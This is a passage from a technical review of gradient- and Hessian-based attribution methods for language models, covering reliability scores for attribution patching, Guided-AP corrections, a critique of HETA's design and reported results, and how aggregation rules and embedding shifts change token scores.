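The error is large for some components and small for most, so it would help to know which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang tested their reliability score on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. Flagging every estimate that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of the bad ones, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

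For 1,000 components, those rates mean:

| | Bad estimate | Acceptable estimate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 144 | 256 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 582 | 600 |
| Total | 162 | 838 | 1,000 |

The flag is more useful for identifying good estimates than bad ones. About 16% of all estimates are bad, but only 3% of unflagged ones are. A researcher could patch the 400 flagged components and accept the other 600 estimates, of which about 18 would be bad.

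The threshold doesn't transfer well. In another test, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged only 7% of Pythia-410M's components and 19% of Gemma-2-2B's. Correcting only those components reduced the median error by 10.1% and 30.1%, respectively, much less than correcting all components.

Another problem is that the proposed workflow uses the score to decide where to compute the second-order correction, even though the score already contains $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ and so computing it already gives the one-step correction. Zhang and Wang report that on GPT-2 a selective correction achieved 97% of the full gain with 28% of the computation, but that figure can't include the computation needed to score every component. The score is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

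The score's overall accuracy was moderate. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, was 0.70, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The 0.70 is hard to reconcile with the table, because using the 0.3 threshold as a yes-or-no test gives an AUC of about 0.79. The full score could do worse only if it ranked components poorly on either side of the threshold.

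Zhang and Wang also divided the components into four groups by patch size. In every group except the one with the smallest patches, the AUC exceeded 0.97 for every model they evaluated. Grouping by the size of the true effect gave the same result. Relative errors are unstable when the effect is close to zero, so poor performance on the smallest effects may matter little. A researcher can tell in advance which patches are small, but can't know which true effects are small without running the patches that the score is meant to replace.

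On the name-swap task, head L4H11 had the seventh-largest true effect of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a shortlist of 20 heads would have left it out. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. That is still only about half the true effect, but the head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold, so it would have been flagged for exact measurement. Patching the top 30 heads in the first-order ranking would also have found it, without second derivatives.

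A report on the LessWrong forum in July 2026, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, uses a closely related criterion for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the first three derivatives of the loss along the vector. The report looks for the largest multiple $c$ of the vector for which the higher-order terms stay within a fraction $\tau$ of the linear one:

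$$\tfrac{1}{2}|d_2|c^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}|d_3|c^3 \le \tau|d_1|c.$$

Without the cubic term, this condition reduces to requiring that Zhang and Wang's reliability score not exceed $\tau$. On eight models, with 120 inputs each, the correlation between the predicted and measured limits ranged from 0.49 to 0.80.

The report also found that attribution patching captured only 23% to 47% of the true effect. This range isn't a general error rate for the method, because it comes from one author's tests of steering vectors at a single strength in three model families. Adding a fixed vector can push an activation much further, or in a less natural direction, than replacing it with its value from a similar prompt. The author also excluded combinations of model and layer without a clean enough signal, where the errors could have been larger or smaller. The result still supports the narrower point that a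 gradient can badly underestimate the effect of a large intervention.

### Learning corrections from a few exact measurements

Exactly patching one component takes little compute, so a few exact patches might show how to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) develop this idea into a method called Guided-AP in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. The method relies on the observation that many components have errors of the same sign on the same prompt.

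For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Rank the components by the size of their first-order estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch a random sample from each group.
2. Subtract each estimate in the sample from its true effect, and take the median of these errors.
3. Add the median to every estimate outside the sample.
4. Spend the remaining budget on patching the components with the largest estimates, and use the exact results for those.

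Using the median makes the correction less sensitive to outliers. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, their median is 0.03 but their mean is 0.124, so using the mean would overcorrect most components. Adding a correction $c$ to an estimate whose error is $e$ helps only if $c$ has the same sign as $e$ and is less than twice the size of $e$.

Guided-AP's main competitor is a simpler method that spends the whole budget on patching the components with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer on Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error for neurons by 17% to 26% relative to this baseline, in the same running time. On Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reduction was 11% to 24%.

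These gains are consistent, but the estimates were already accurate overall. Guided-AP's total error on Gemma was about 1% of the total effect, and both methods found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons. The gains therefore matter more for measuring thousands of small effects accurately than for finding a few important neurons.

The correction depends on the sample being random. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it for Gemma on the name-swap task. Errors in the largest estimates are evidently a poor guide to errors in the rest, so checking a shortlist doesn't show that the unchecked scores are equally accurate.

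If a component has similar errors across prompts for the same task, its average error measured on earlier prompts can also be used to correct its average estimate on new ones. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any patches on the new prompts. The second-order correction helped least on this task, although the two experiments used different models and measures.

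On the name-swap task, however, the same procedure increased the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Zhang, Zheng and Wang think biased sampling is a likely cause, because the calibration patches covered only heads with large estimates on those prompts. A head's error when its estimate is unusually large may differ from its average error.

Corrections can also be learned from curvature instead of exact patches. This method multiplies the Hessian by a vector that gives each component a random sign, so that interactions between components, which would distort a combined calculation, average out over repeated draws. On factual completion, these corrections reduced the error of the average effects by 46%, less than corrections learned from exact patches did. But they improved the name-swap averages for Qwen2.5-7B, which the corrections from exact patches had made less accurate.

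In a comparison on Gemma-2-9B, the single-prompt version of Guided-AP had a lower error for single components than the selective second-order correction, the multi-step correction and Integrated Gradients, at the settings tested. Learning from earlier prompts takes longer to justify the computation it requires. Zhang, Zheng and Wang project that the benefit of correcting average effects outweighs the added computation after 500 to 2,700 prompts, in the settings where it helps at all. For shorter analyses, they find that it is better to use the same computation to patch more components.

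## Hessian-based word scores for generated text

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) scores words by their influence on each token that a model generates. It treats strong curvature at a token, measured with the Hessian, as a sign that the token matters, and combines this with two other measures. This use of the Hessian is harder to check than a second-order correction to attribution patching, which a researcher can check by running the real patch.

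A sentiment classifier produces one output per text, so one set of word scores explains it, but a generating model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, and each prediction needs its own set. For a 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt, the first answer token has 1,000 earlier tokens to score and the last has 1,199, which makes about 220,000 scores in total. Pan, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, point out that the work grows with the square of the sequence length. They also find that when a model writes out its reasoning, the intermediate tokens absorb much of the attribution, so little of it gets back to the prompt. The "Le chien est noir" example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Nguyen notes that diffusion language models, which refine or unmask a text in stages, may have no next token to explain, so an explanation may have to target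 a stage of the process instead.

### How HETA scores a token

HETA explains the prediction at one position $T$. It computes three numbers for each earlier token $i$.

The first, $M_i$, measures how much information attention could have carried from token $i$ to the target. To compute it, HETA uses attention rollout, which follows the attention weights back through the layers. It multiplies the result for each head by the size of the vector that the head copies from the token, adds up the products and rescales the totals so that $M$ sums to one over all tokens.

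The second is curvature. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the target's log-probability with respect to the embeddings, and $H_{ii}$ the block that pairs token $i$'s coordinates with each other. HETA draws $m$ random vectors $r_k$ whose entries are 1 or −1, computes Hessian-vector products, and averages the sums of the absolute values:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert H_{ii}\, r_k \rVert_1.$$

The third is the effect of masking the token. If $P$ is the model's distribution over the next token and $P^{(i)}$ is the distribution after masking token $i$, the score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is zero when masking changes nothing:

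$$I_i = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{P^{(i)}(v)}.$$

The final score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

with $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$ by default. For an answer of several tokens, HETA adds up the scores from each position. At later positions, earlier answer tokens take a share of $M$, so the prompt can lose attribution in the way that Pan and colleagues describe.

In practice, $M$ acts as a multiplier. Pramanik and colleagues call it a causal gate because it excludes tokens with no path to the target, but ordinary softmax attention gives every earlier token some weight, so $M$ excludes none of them. HETA also gives a low score to a token with little attention flow, even if masking that token changes the prediction completely, although Pramanik and colleagues warn that attention weights are an unreliable guide to what affects the output.

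The estimator above also computes only part of the curvature term. The paper credits this term with capturing interactions, and the appendix defines it using all of a token's rows in the Hessian, but the estimator discards the entries shared with other tokens. For example, if the target is $x_1x_2$ and each word has one coordinate, both curvature scores are zero, even though neither word has any effect without the other.

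### The two-word classifier again

The classifier for "superb, slow" has no attention, so each word has an $M$ of ½ in the table. Masking replaces a word's embedding with zeros.

| Word | Curvature $S$ | Masking $I$ | HETA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.271 | 1.075 | 0.337 |
| slow | 0.271 | 0.017 | 0.072 |

The curvature scores are equal because both embeddings pass through the same weights, so only masking gives the two words different scores. "Slow" gets a positive score although it counts against the prediction. None of the three components can be negative, so HETA's scores can't show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it.

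The balance between curvature and masking depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every embedding were a tenth as long and the weights ten times as large, the classifier would make the same predictions, but $S$ would be 27.1 for both words. The HETA scores would then be 7.04 and 6.78, so the words would look about equally important. Neither the formula nor the published algorithm rescales $S$ to prevent this.

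HETA also depends little on which token the model generated. $M$ doesn't depend on that token because the model's input ends just before it, and $I$ doesn't because it compares whole distributions. In a piecewise linear network, the Hessian of the log-probability doesn't depend on the token either. After "She poured a cup of", such a network would give the prompt the same scores for "tea" as for "coffee". A transformer's logits are curved, so its Hessian does depend on the token, but Pramanik and colleagues offer a Gauss–Newton approximation for numerical stability that drops the term containing this dependence. HETA is therefore better suited to finding which words shape the distribution than to explaining why the model chose one token over another.

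### Does curvature detect what the gradient misses?

Pramanik and colleagues justify the Hessian by pointing to saturation. Their example is softplus, $f(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, at a very negative $z$. The gradient is almost zero there, but so is the second derivative:

$$f'(z)=\sigma(z), \qquad f''(z)=\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z)).$$

At $z=-10$, the first and second derivatives of softplus are both about 0.000045. Increasing $z$ to 1 raises the function by 1.31. The first-order estimate of that change is 0.0005, and adding the second-order term brings it to about 0.003, a quarter of one percent of the real change. Since $1-\sigma(z)$ is nearly 1 on the flat left side, the second derivative, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, practically equals the first, $\sigma(z)$, and adds no information.

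The Taylor formula in the paper hides this problem because it evaluates the Hessian at an unspecified point between the two inputs, which makes the expansion exact. HETA computes the Hessian at the actual input instead. The Hessian at the input does help at a different kind of flat point, such as the bottom of $x^2$, where the gradient is 0 but the second derivative is 2.

The appendix uses $\max(0,\ x_1+x_2-2)$ at the input $(0,0)$, where every derivative, including the second, is zero. Pramanik and colleagues add that Integrated Gradients also fails on this function, because it gives both features a score of zero with a baseline of $(-1,-1)$. But the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so the scores should sum to zero.

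Masking is the part of HETA that can handle saturation, because it makes a large change and measures the result. It needs no derivatives.

### The cheaper version and its cost

Each token requires a masked forward pass and at least one Hessian-vector product. To reduce the work, Pramanik and colleagues approximate the curvature with 64 directions and divide the text into 512-token windows that overlap by half. For Llama-3.1-70B they compute second-order terms only in the last six of its 80 layers.

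On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they report that the approximation and windows cut the time for 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens from 455 to 245 seconds and memory from 53.2 to 31.7 GB. Quality fell slightly, with the deletion score dropping from 0.61 to 0.58. This score measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed. For Llama-3.1-70B with six layers, the same shortcuts cut the time for 500 texts of 2,048 tokens from 1,180 to 620 seconds.

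These times are difficult to believe. The full method needs about a million masked passes for the 1,000 texts. GPT-J would need about five and a half hours for those passes, before computing any curvature, even if it reused all the computation for tokens before the masked one and ran at the theoretical peak speed of the A100 graphics card that the paper names. The paper also gives 455 seconds for texts half as long. The code may use shortcuts that the published algorithm omits, or the times may cover only part of the work, but the reported times are not a safe basis for planning an experiment.

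### Main results

The evaluation covers four models and three existing datasets. In LongRA, distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". TellMeWhy contains questions about story characters' motives, and the WikiBio task is to continue biographies. The main metric, Soft-NC, measures how much perturbing the input according to the scores shifts the output distribution.

Pramanik and colleagues also built a dataset of 2,000 mixed paragraphs. Each joins an irrelevant passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. An alignment score rises with attribution on the evidence and falls with attribution on the story. The table gives results for GPT-J, including those of ReAgent, an earlier method for generative models that doesn't need access to their internals.

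| Method | Soft-NC, LongRA | Deletion score, LongRA | Alignment, mixed paragraphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HETA | 10.3 | 0.60 | 4.80 |
| ReAgent | 1.68 | 0.57 | 3.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 0.52 | −0.34 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.53 | −0.44 |

HETA ranks first on every metric, but the size of its lead varies widely. It beats Integrated Gradients by a factor of 5.5 on Soft-NC but by only 15% on the deletion score. GiLOT, a method based on optimal transport, has a deletion score of 0.59, and the reported standard deviation across runs is as high as 0.04, so HETA's lead over GiLOT on this metric could be noise. The paper also doesn't state which baseline it used for Integrated Gradients, a choice that made a large difference in Enguehard's experiments.

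Two further tests check stability, using Phi-3 on TellMeWhy. One adds random noise to the embeddings and measures the standard deviation of each token's score. The other rewrites active sentences as passive ones and correlates the rankings of matching words between the two versions.

| Version | Variation under noise | Active/passive correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full HETA | 0.025 | 0.91 |
| Attention flow only | 0.031 | 0.72 |
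| Masking only | 0.022 | 0.70 |
| Hessian only | 0.087 | 0.54 |

The Hessian is the least stable component in both tests. The noise figures also depend on the scale of the scores, since halving every score would halve the variation without improving the explanation.

HETA's metrics changed by less than 1% when temperature and other sampling settings were varied, while those of its competitors typically changed by 2% to 5%. Pramanik and colleagues credit this stability to the design of all three of HETA's components. A simpler explanation is that sampling settings can change which token the model generates, and HETA's scores depend little on which token that is.

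### How much the Hessian adds

HETA masks a token to see how the distribution shifts, which is close to what Soft-NC measures. This resemblance might contribute to HETA's lead, but the ablations on GPT-J don't support it as the whole explanation. Masking alone scored 2.23 on Soft-NC, below the Hessian alone (2.89) and attention flow alone (3.12). The Hessian and masking together reached 4.31, and all three components reached 9.78.

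Pramanik and colleagues write that removing the Hessian term lowers Soft-NC from 9.78 to 3.12 or 2.23, but both of those versions also lack another component. No version combines attention flow and masking without the Hessian, so the results don't isolate its effect on Soft-NC.

A separate experiment removes one component at a time and averages the results over four models, using three measures. The first is how often the top five tokens include one from the known evidence after a patch inserts that evidence into a distracting text. The second is a deletion score on texts with an altered answer, and the third is overlap with labelled evidence for answers of several tokens.

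| Version | Evidence in top five | Deletion score, altered texts | Overlap with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full HETA | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Without Hessian | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Without masking | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Without attention flow | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| ReAgent | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The Hessian helps somewhat here, but removing it hurts HETA's results less than removing any other component. Without the Hessian, HETA still beats every competing method and keeps about 70% of its lead over Integrated Gradients.

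The best evidence that curvature specifically helps comes from replacing the Hessian term with squared gradients, which lowered the deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52. But squared gradients have a different scale from second derivatives, so the replacement also changes the balance with masking, which could explain part of the drop.

Several of the ablation figures are inconsistent. The 9.78 for full HETA is supposedly an average over the three datasets, but the main results for GPT-J are 10.3, 9.2 and 3.80, which average 7.77. Giving every token the same $M$ should produce the same ranking as leaving $M$ out, because it multiplies all the scores by one constant. Yet the active/passive correlation was 0.61 with equal weights and 0.68 without weights. This gap of 0.07 is nearly as large as the 0.09 that the Hessian adds to the top-five measure, although the two come from different experiments.

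### Alignment scores that exceed their maximum

The appendix defines the alignment score, which the paper calls Dependent Sentence Attribution, as the attribution on labelled evidence minus the attribution on the irrelevant story. The paper first rescales the scores to sum to one over the two passages. If a method puts 0.5 on the evidence, 0.2 on the story and the rest on other words of the science passage, its alignment is 0.3. HETA's scores can't be negative, so its alignment can't exceed 1.

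The reported values are 4.25 to 5.10, but the maximum is 1 under either definition, and neither includes a scaling factor. The main-text definition is slightly different because it counts only tokens that the method selects as important. *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, an earlier workshop version by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, reports the same values with the same main-text definition.

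Multiplying every score by a common factor, such as 10, would not change the ranking. But five methods, including Integrated Gradients, score between −0.52 and −0.09 across the four models, while the other five score between 2.05 and 5.10. The two groups may be on different scales, and if so, comparing them means little.

A separate weakness is that the labels came from two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, though the paper sometimes calls them human annotations. The dataset keeps only the tokens that both models marked. Two human experts checked 200 examples and judged that 93% of the marked tokens were correct and that the labels included 88% of the tokens that should have been marked. The labels are therefore a reasonable record of where the answer appears in the text.

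They don't show what the evaluated model used. In one example, the question is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, and the passage before it names the leaves. A model that learned this fact in training could answer from the question alone, and a faithful method would then give the passage little weight. That method would get a lower alignment score as a result, so the score measures plausibility, even with the scale corrected.

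## How the choice of feature changes the explanation

For a fixed model, sentence and target function, one gradient can produce many explanations, depending on what receives a score. The backward pass computes a value for every coordinate of every embedding. Scoring tokens, words, phrases or learned features requires further choices, and some of these choices affect the ranking more than switching attribution methods does.

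### Adding up a token's coordinates

Suppose a word with the embedding (1, 1) occurs twice in a sentence. The gradient is (3, −3) at the first occurrence and (1, 1) at the second.

| Rule | First occurrence | Second occurrence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| L1 norm of the gradient (sum of absolute values) | 6 | 2 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 |
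| L2 norm of the separate products | 4.24 | 1.41 |

The norms rank the first occurrence higher, while the mean and gradient times input rank it lower. In a linear model, the zero is the correct contribution because replacing the first occurrence with zeros would leave the output unchanged. The 4.24 also correctly measures how much a small change in the worst direction could matter. The L1 and L2 norms can also disagree with each other. For example, a gradient of (3, 0) has a larger L2 norm than (2, 2), 3 against 2.83, but a smaller L1 norm, 3 against 4.

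*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared two of these rules on three kinds of network. Both rules multiply each gradient coordinate by the matching input coordinate, but one takes the mean of the products and the other takes their L2 norm. The study's overall score averages five properties, including faithfulness and agreement with human annotations. For a transformer that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the L2 version scored 0.796 and the mean version 0.364. On film reviews, the mean version scored 0.432, worse than random scores (0.517).

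The mean of the products is gradient times input divided by the number of coordinates, which is the same for every token, so the division can't change the ranking. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words, but a more likely cause is that positive and negative products cancel. If the positive products in one embedding add up to 100 and the negative ones to −99, an error of 2% in either total can reverse the sign of the score.

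In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) provide better evidence for cancellation. They gave multilingual classifiers the same sentence pairs in English and four other languages, matched words across languages, and correlated their scores. They treat a high correlation as a sign of faithfulness.

| Method | Mean over coordinates | L2 norm |
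| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.059 | 0.720 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.188 | 0.610 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.003 | 0.566 |
| Saliency (absolute gradient) | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| Layer activation | 0.555 | 0.697 |

Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLU units, and these classifiers use a smooth activation function. It should therefore return the ordinary gradient, which would explain why its L2 result equals that of saliency. The only remaining difference is that saliency takes absolute values before averaging, which raises the correlation from 0.003 to 0.568.

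The table is weaker evidence that the L2 norm is faithful. Layer activation has the second-highest correlation, although it only records the size of a layer's activations. It doesn't depend on the output being explained, so its results are the same to four decimal places whether the target is the prediction or the loss. Scores can evidently agree across translations because the same kinds of words have large vectors in every language. The L2 version of gradient times input includes the size of the embedding, so part of its lead over saliency may have the same cause.

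Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* how much token rankings can differ between scoring methods. In one film-review sentence, the token "eastwood" had the highest score under the L2 norm and the lowest under gradient times input. On BERT models with planted shortcut words, the L1 and L2 norms found at least 87% of those words, while the mean found at most 46%. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports less extreme disagreement for a news classifier, where the gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their 11 highest-scoring features.

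More recent work still uses several rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm but reports only the better result, which favours the gradient method and hides how much the choice mattered. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses gradient norms and gradient times input to explain why a generative model preferred one token over another. It defines this contrastive score as the difference between the two tokens' scores, but for the norms it takes the norm of the difference between their gradients, which can give a different result. If the gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the difference between their norms is 0, but the norm of their difference is 4.24.

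### Where the embedding space has its origin

Gradient times input measures an embedding from zero, but the location of zero in an embedding space is arbitrary. Take a model with the output $f = w\cdot e + b$. Add a vector $c$ to every embedding and replace $b$ with $b - w\cdot c$. The output is then

$$w\cdot(e+c) + b - w\cdot c = w\cdot e + b,$$

so every prediction is the same as before. The gradient is still $w$, but the score changes from $w\cdot e$ to $w\cdot e + w\cdot c$. The table applies three shifts to the two-word classifier for "superb, slow", where $w = (1, 2)$.

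| Shift $c$ | Score of "superb" | Score of "slow" | Bias | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | +4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | +7 | +2 | −6 | 3 |
| (−4, 0) | 0 | −5 | +8 | 3 |

"Slow" can count for or against a positive review, and "superb" can count for nothing, although the three classifiers behave identically on every input.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took values from −1 to 0, with its biases adjusted to compensate. The gradient maps were identical, but the gradient-times-input maps differed. Integrated Gradients also changed when its baseline was zero, but not when the baseline was a black image, because the pixel value for black moved with the scale. When Kindermans and colleagues instead added a chequered pattern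 to every image, Integrated Gradients changed even with the black baseline.

They tested no text models, but the same change works in BERT, which first adds a position vector to each word's embedding. Adding $c$ to every word embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves a BERT classifier's predictions unchanged. GPT-2 also uses the word embeddings to compute its logits, so the shift adds the same amount to every logit, which the softmax cancels.

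In these models, each token has its own gradient $g_k$, so the shift $c$ changes each token's score by $g_k\cdot c$, and the ranking can change. If a sentence has 20 tokens whose gradients are linearly independent, some shift $c$ will produce any given set of 20 scores. Ordinary training doesn't search for such a shift, but nothing in it makes the zero vector represent "no word" either. Measuring from the embedding of a real token, such as the mask token, avoids this particular problem because that embedding shifts with all the others.

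A shift does not change the gradient norms, but the L1 norm depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees can change the gradient (3, −3) into (4.24, 0), which reduces its L1 norm from 6 to 4.24 but leaves its L2 norm at 4.24. In models such as Llama, which normalise a vector only by its overall size, one can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights so that every output stays the same. That rotation does not change the L2 norm or gradient times input.

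### From pieces of words to words and sentences

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can split into the tokens "\_sp" and "ending", but a reader wants one score for the word. Suppose the gradient-times-input scores are +3 for "\_sp" and −2 for "ending". Suppose also that the next word, "money", is a single token with a score of +1.5.

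| Rule | "spending" | "money" | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | +1 | +1.5 | money |
| Mean | +0.5 | +1.5 | money |
| Maximum | +3 | +1.5 | spending |

The sum is the natural choice for gradient times input because it equals the first-order estimate of the effect of setting both pieces to zero. The mean describes a typical piece, and the maximum ignores the counter-evidence in "ending".

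Whether the scores of a word's pieces add up to the score of the whole word depends on the norm. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* points out that the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm are additive. The plain L2 norm is not. If two pieces have gradients with L2 norms of 3 and 4, the combined gradient has a norm of 5 rather than 7, although the squares add up (9 + 16 = 25). Adding plain L2 norms therefore gives a word with several pieces a higher score than the norm of its whole gradient. Even an additive norm tends to favour such words, because it is never negative. If noise gives every piece a background score of 1, a rare word split into four pieces starts with a score of 4, while a common word in one piece starts with 1.

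This length effect grows when the unit is a sentence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adds up the L1 gradient norms of all the tokens in a source, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token-to-token scores between two sentences. If a 40-token sentence scores 0.1 per token and a 5-token sentence scores 0.5 per token, the longer sentence ranks higher by sum (4 to 2.5) and the shorter one by mean (0.5 to 0.1). The sum is suited to measuring what a whole sentence contributed, and the mean to finding where the evidence is densest.

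*GBC* (2026) scores how much one language model's message affects another's output. It lists four scoring rules, which take either the mean or the maximum over tokens of either the gradient's L1 norm or the gradient multiplied by the input. It justifies the maximum as a way to reduce noise from irrelevant tokens. But a longer message has more chances to contain one extreme score, so the maximum also favours long messages.

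Changing the tokenizer changes which features are scored. *ABLE* (2026) compares language models by their gradient-times-input scores on multiple-choice questions, with one score for each pair of question token and answer option. A question with four options yields 80 scores if one model's tokenizer splits it into 20 tokens, and 100 if another's splits it into 25. Comparing the two lists requires converting them to shared units, such as words, using one of the rules above. The two models' explanations may then differ because of the rule or the tokenizer, rather than because the models rely on different things.

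Splitting text into finer pieces doesn't necessarily give a better explanation. *The Query Channel* (2026) suggests that very fine tokenization may limit how well token-masking methods can recover a faithful explanation. A piece may also have no meaning of its own to explain. For example, the Captum paper notes that changing only "Palm" in the name of a Florida city can produce a city that doesn't exist. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) treats subwords as an open problem and calls for methods that can handle them.

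### The layer at which the gradient is taken

A token's score also depends on where in the network one multiplies the gradient by the activation. Suppose a model reads two tokens whose embeddings are the single numbers 2 and 3. Its only layer adds the first number to the number at the second position, and the model outputs the sum.

| Where the score is measured | First position | Second position | Sum |
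| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After the layer | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Both rows account for the whole output. The first shows which token the information came from, and the second shows where it is after the layer. In a real model, the logits for the next token depend only on the last position of the final layer, so for the prompt "The capital of France is", scores at that layer would give everything to "is" and nothing to "France". The same caution applies to layer-by-layer maps, such as those in the clinical risk study. A high score in a late layer belongs to a position, and the word at that position may have contributed little of the information there.

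Moving the measurement past a single operation can matter just as much. BERT normalises the sum of its word, position and segment vectors as soon as it has added them, so doubling that sum changes nothing later in the network. If $f(\alpha e) = f(e)$ for every positive $\alpha$, differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\nabla f(e)\cdot e = 0.$$

If rescaling any token's embedding $e$ leaves the output of $f$ unchanged, gradient times input at the embeddings is zero for every token, however important the token is. For example, let $f$ divide $e$ by its length and return the first coordinate. At $e = (3, 4)$, the output is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the score is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. If we instead use the divided vector, (0.6, 0.8), as the feature, the gradient is (1, 0) and the score is 0.6. Treating the length as a constant when computing the gradient,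 as GIM does with the scaling factor in layer normalisation, gives a score of 0.6 for both features.

This may explain an odd result in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* On BERT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline had exactly the same precision in all nine tests, whether the target was a logit or a probability and whether the integral used 100 or 1,000 steps. Bastings and colleagues conclude that extra steps from a zero baseline make no difference. If they scored the summed vector before normalisation, the output would stay constant along the whole path from zero, so all the gradients on the path would be parallel and the two methods would always rank the tokens identically. The scores would also be little more than rounding error.

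Normalisation can't be the only reason that gradient times input performs badly. The L2 version also beat the mean version on the convolutional networks and LSTMs that Atanasova and colleagues tested, and they describe no normalisation in those models.

### Scoring groups of features

Adding up token scores treats a phrase as a collection of separate parts. Singla and colleagues wanted the group itself to be the feature. They define the importance of a group as the largest increase in the loss from changing at most $k$ features by a limited total amount. Searching every possible group would take too long, so they replace the limit on $k$ with a penalty on the sum of absolute changes:

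$$\max_{\Delta}\; g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta - \lambda_1\lVert\Delta\rVert_1 - \lambda_2\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2.$$

The $\lambda_1$ penalty has a corner at zero, which makes ordinary gradient steps converge poorly. Singla and colleagues therefore use a proximal method, which repeats two operations:

1. Take a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on everything except the $\lambda_1$ penalty.
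2. Move every entry of $\Delta$ towards zero by $\lambda_1\alpha$, and set it to exactly zero if it would cross.

Entries that end at zero are outside the group. To choose $\lambda_1$, they start at 0.00001 and multiply by ten until the whole map is zero. Among the maps in which at least 75% of the pixels are zero, they keep the one with the highest loss. Because this rule requires a sparse map, the final map's sparsity isn't evidence that the model relies on few pixels.

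Without the Hessian term, the method doesn't find groups in any useful sense. The exact solution is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g_j)\,\max(|g_j|-\lambda_1,\,0)}{2\lambda_2},$$

which is the gradient with its small entries removed and the others reduced by a constant. Whether feature $j$ belongs to the group depends only on its own gradient. Features can affect one another only through $H$. With a gradient of (3, 0.5), $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 1.5$ and a Hessian whose entries are all 1, the first-order solution is (0.67, 0) and the second-order solution is (1.17, 0.33). The second feature enters the group because changing the first one makes it matter more.

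If every gradient entry is smaller than $\lambda_1$, the best $\Delta$ is zero even with the Hessian, so the method can't find two features that matter only in combination.

Singla and colleagues compared grouped maps of ImageNet photographs with gradient maps made equally sparse by cutting off small values, and judged by eye that the grouped maps were less noisy. Under the formula for the first-order version, both maps should keep the same entries, so a visible difference must come from how the remaining values are scaled or from stopping the optimiser after ten iterations.

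On text, the penalty would act on separate embedding coordinates. It could keep coordinate 12 of a word and discard coordinate 13, a distinction that means nothing to a reader. To keep or discard whole tokens, the penalty would have to apply to the L2 norm of each token's change vector, $\lambda_1\sum_k\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2$, which statisticians call the group lasso. The first-order solution then keeps only the tokens whose gradient norm exceeds $\lambda_1$, so it ranks tokens as the plain L2 norm does.

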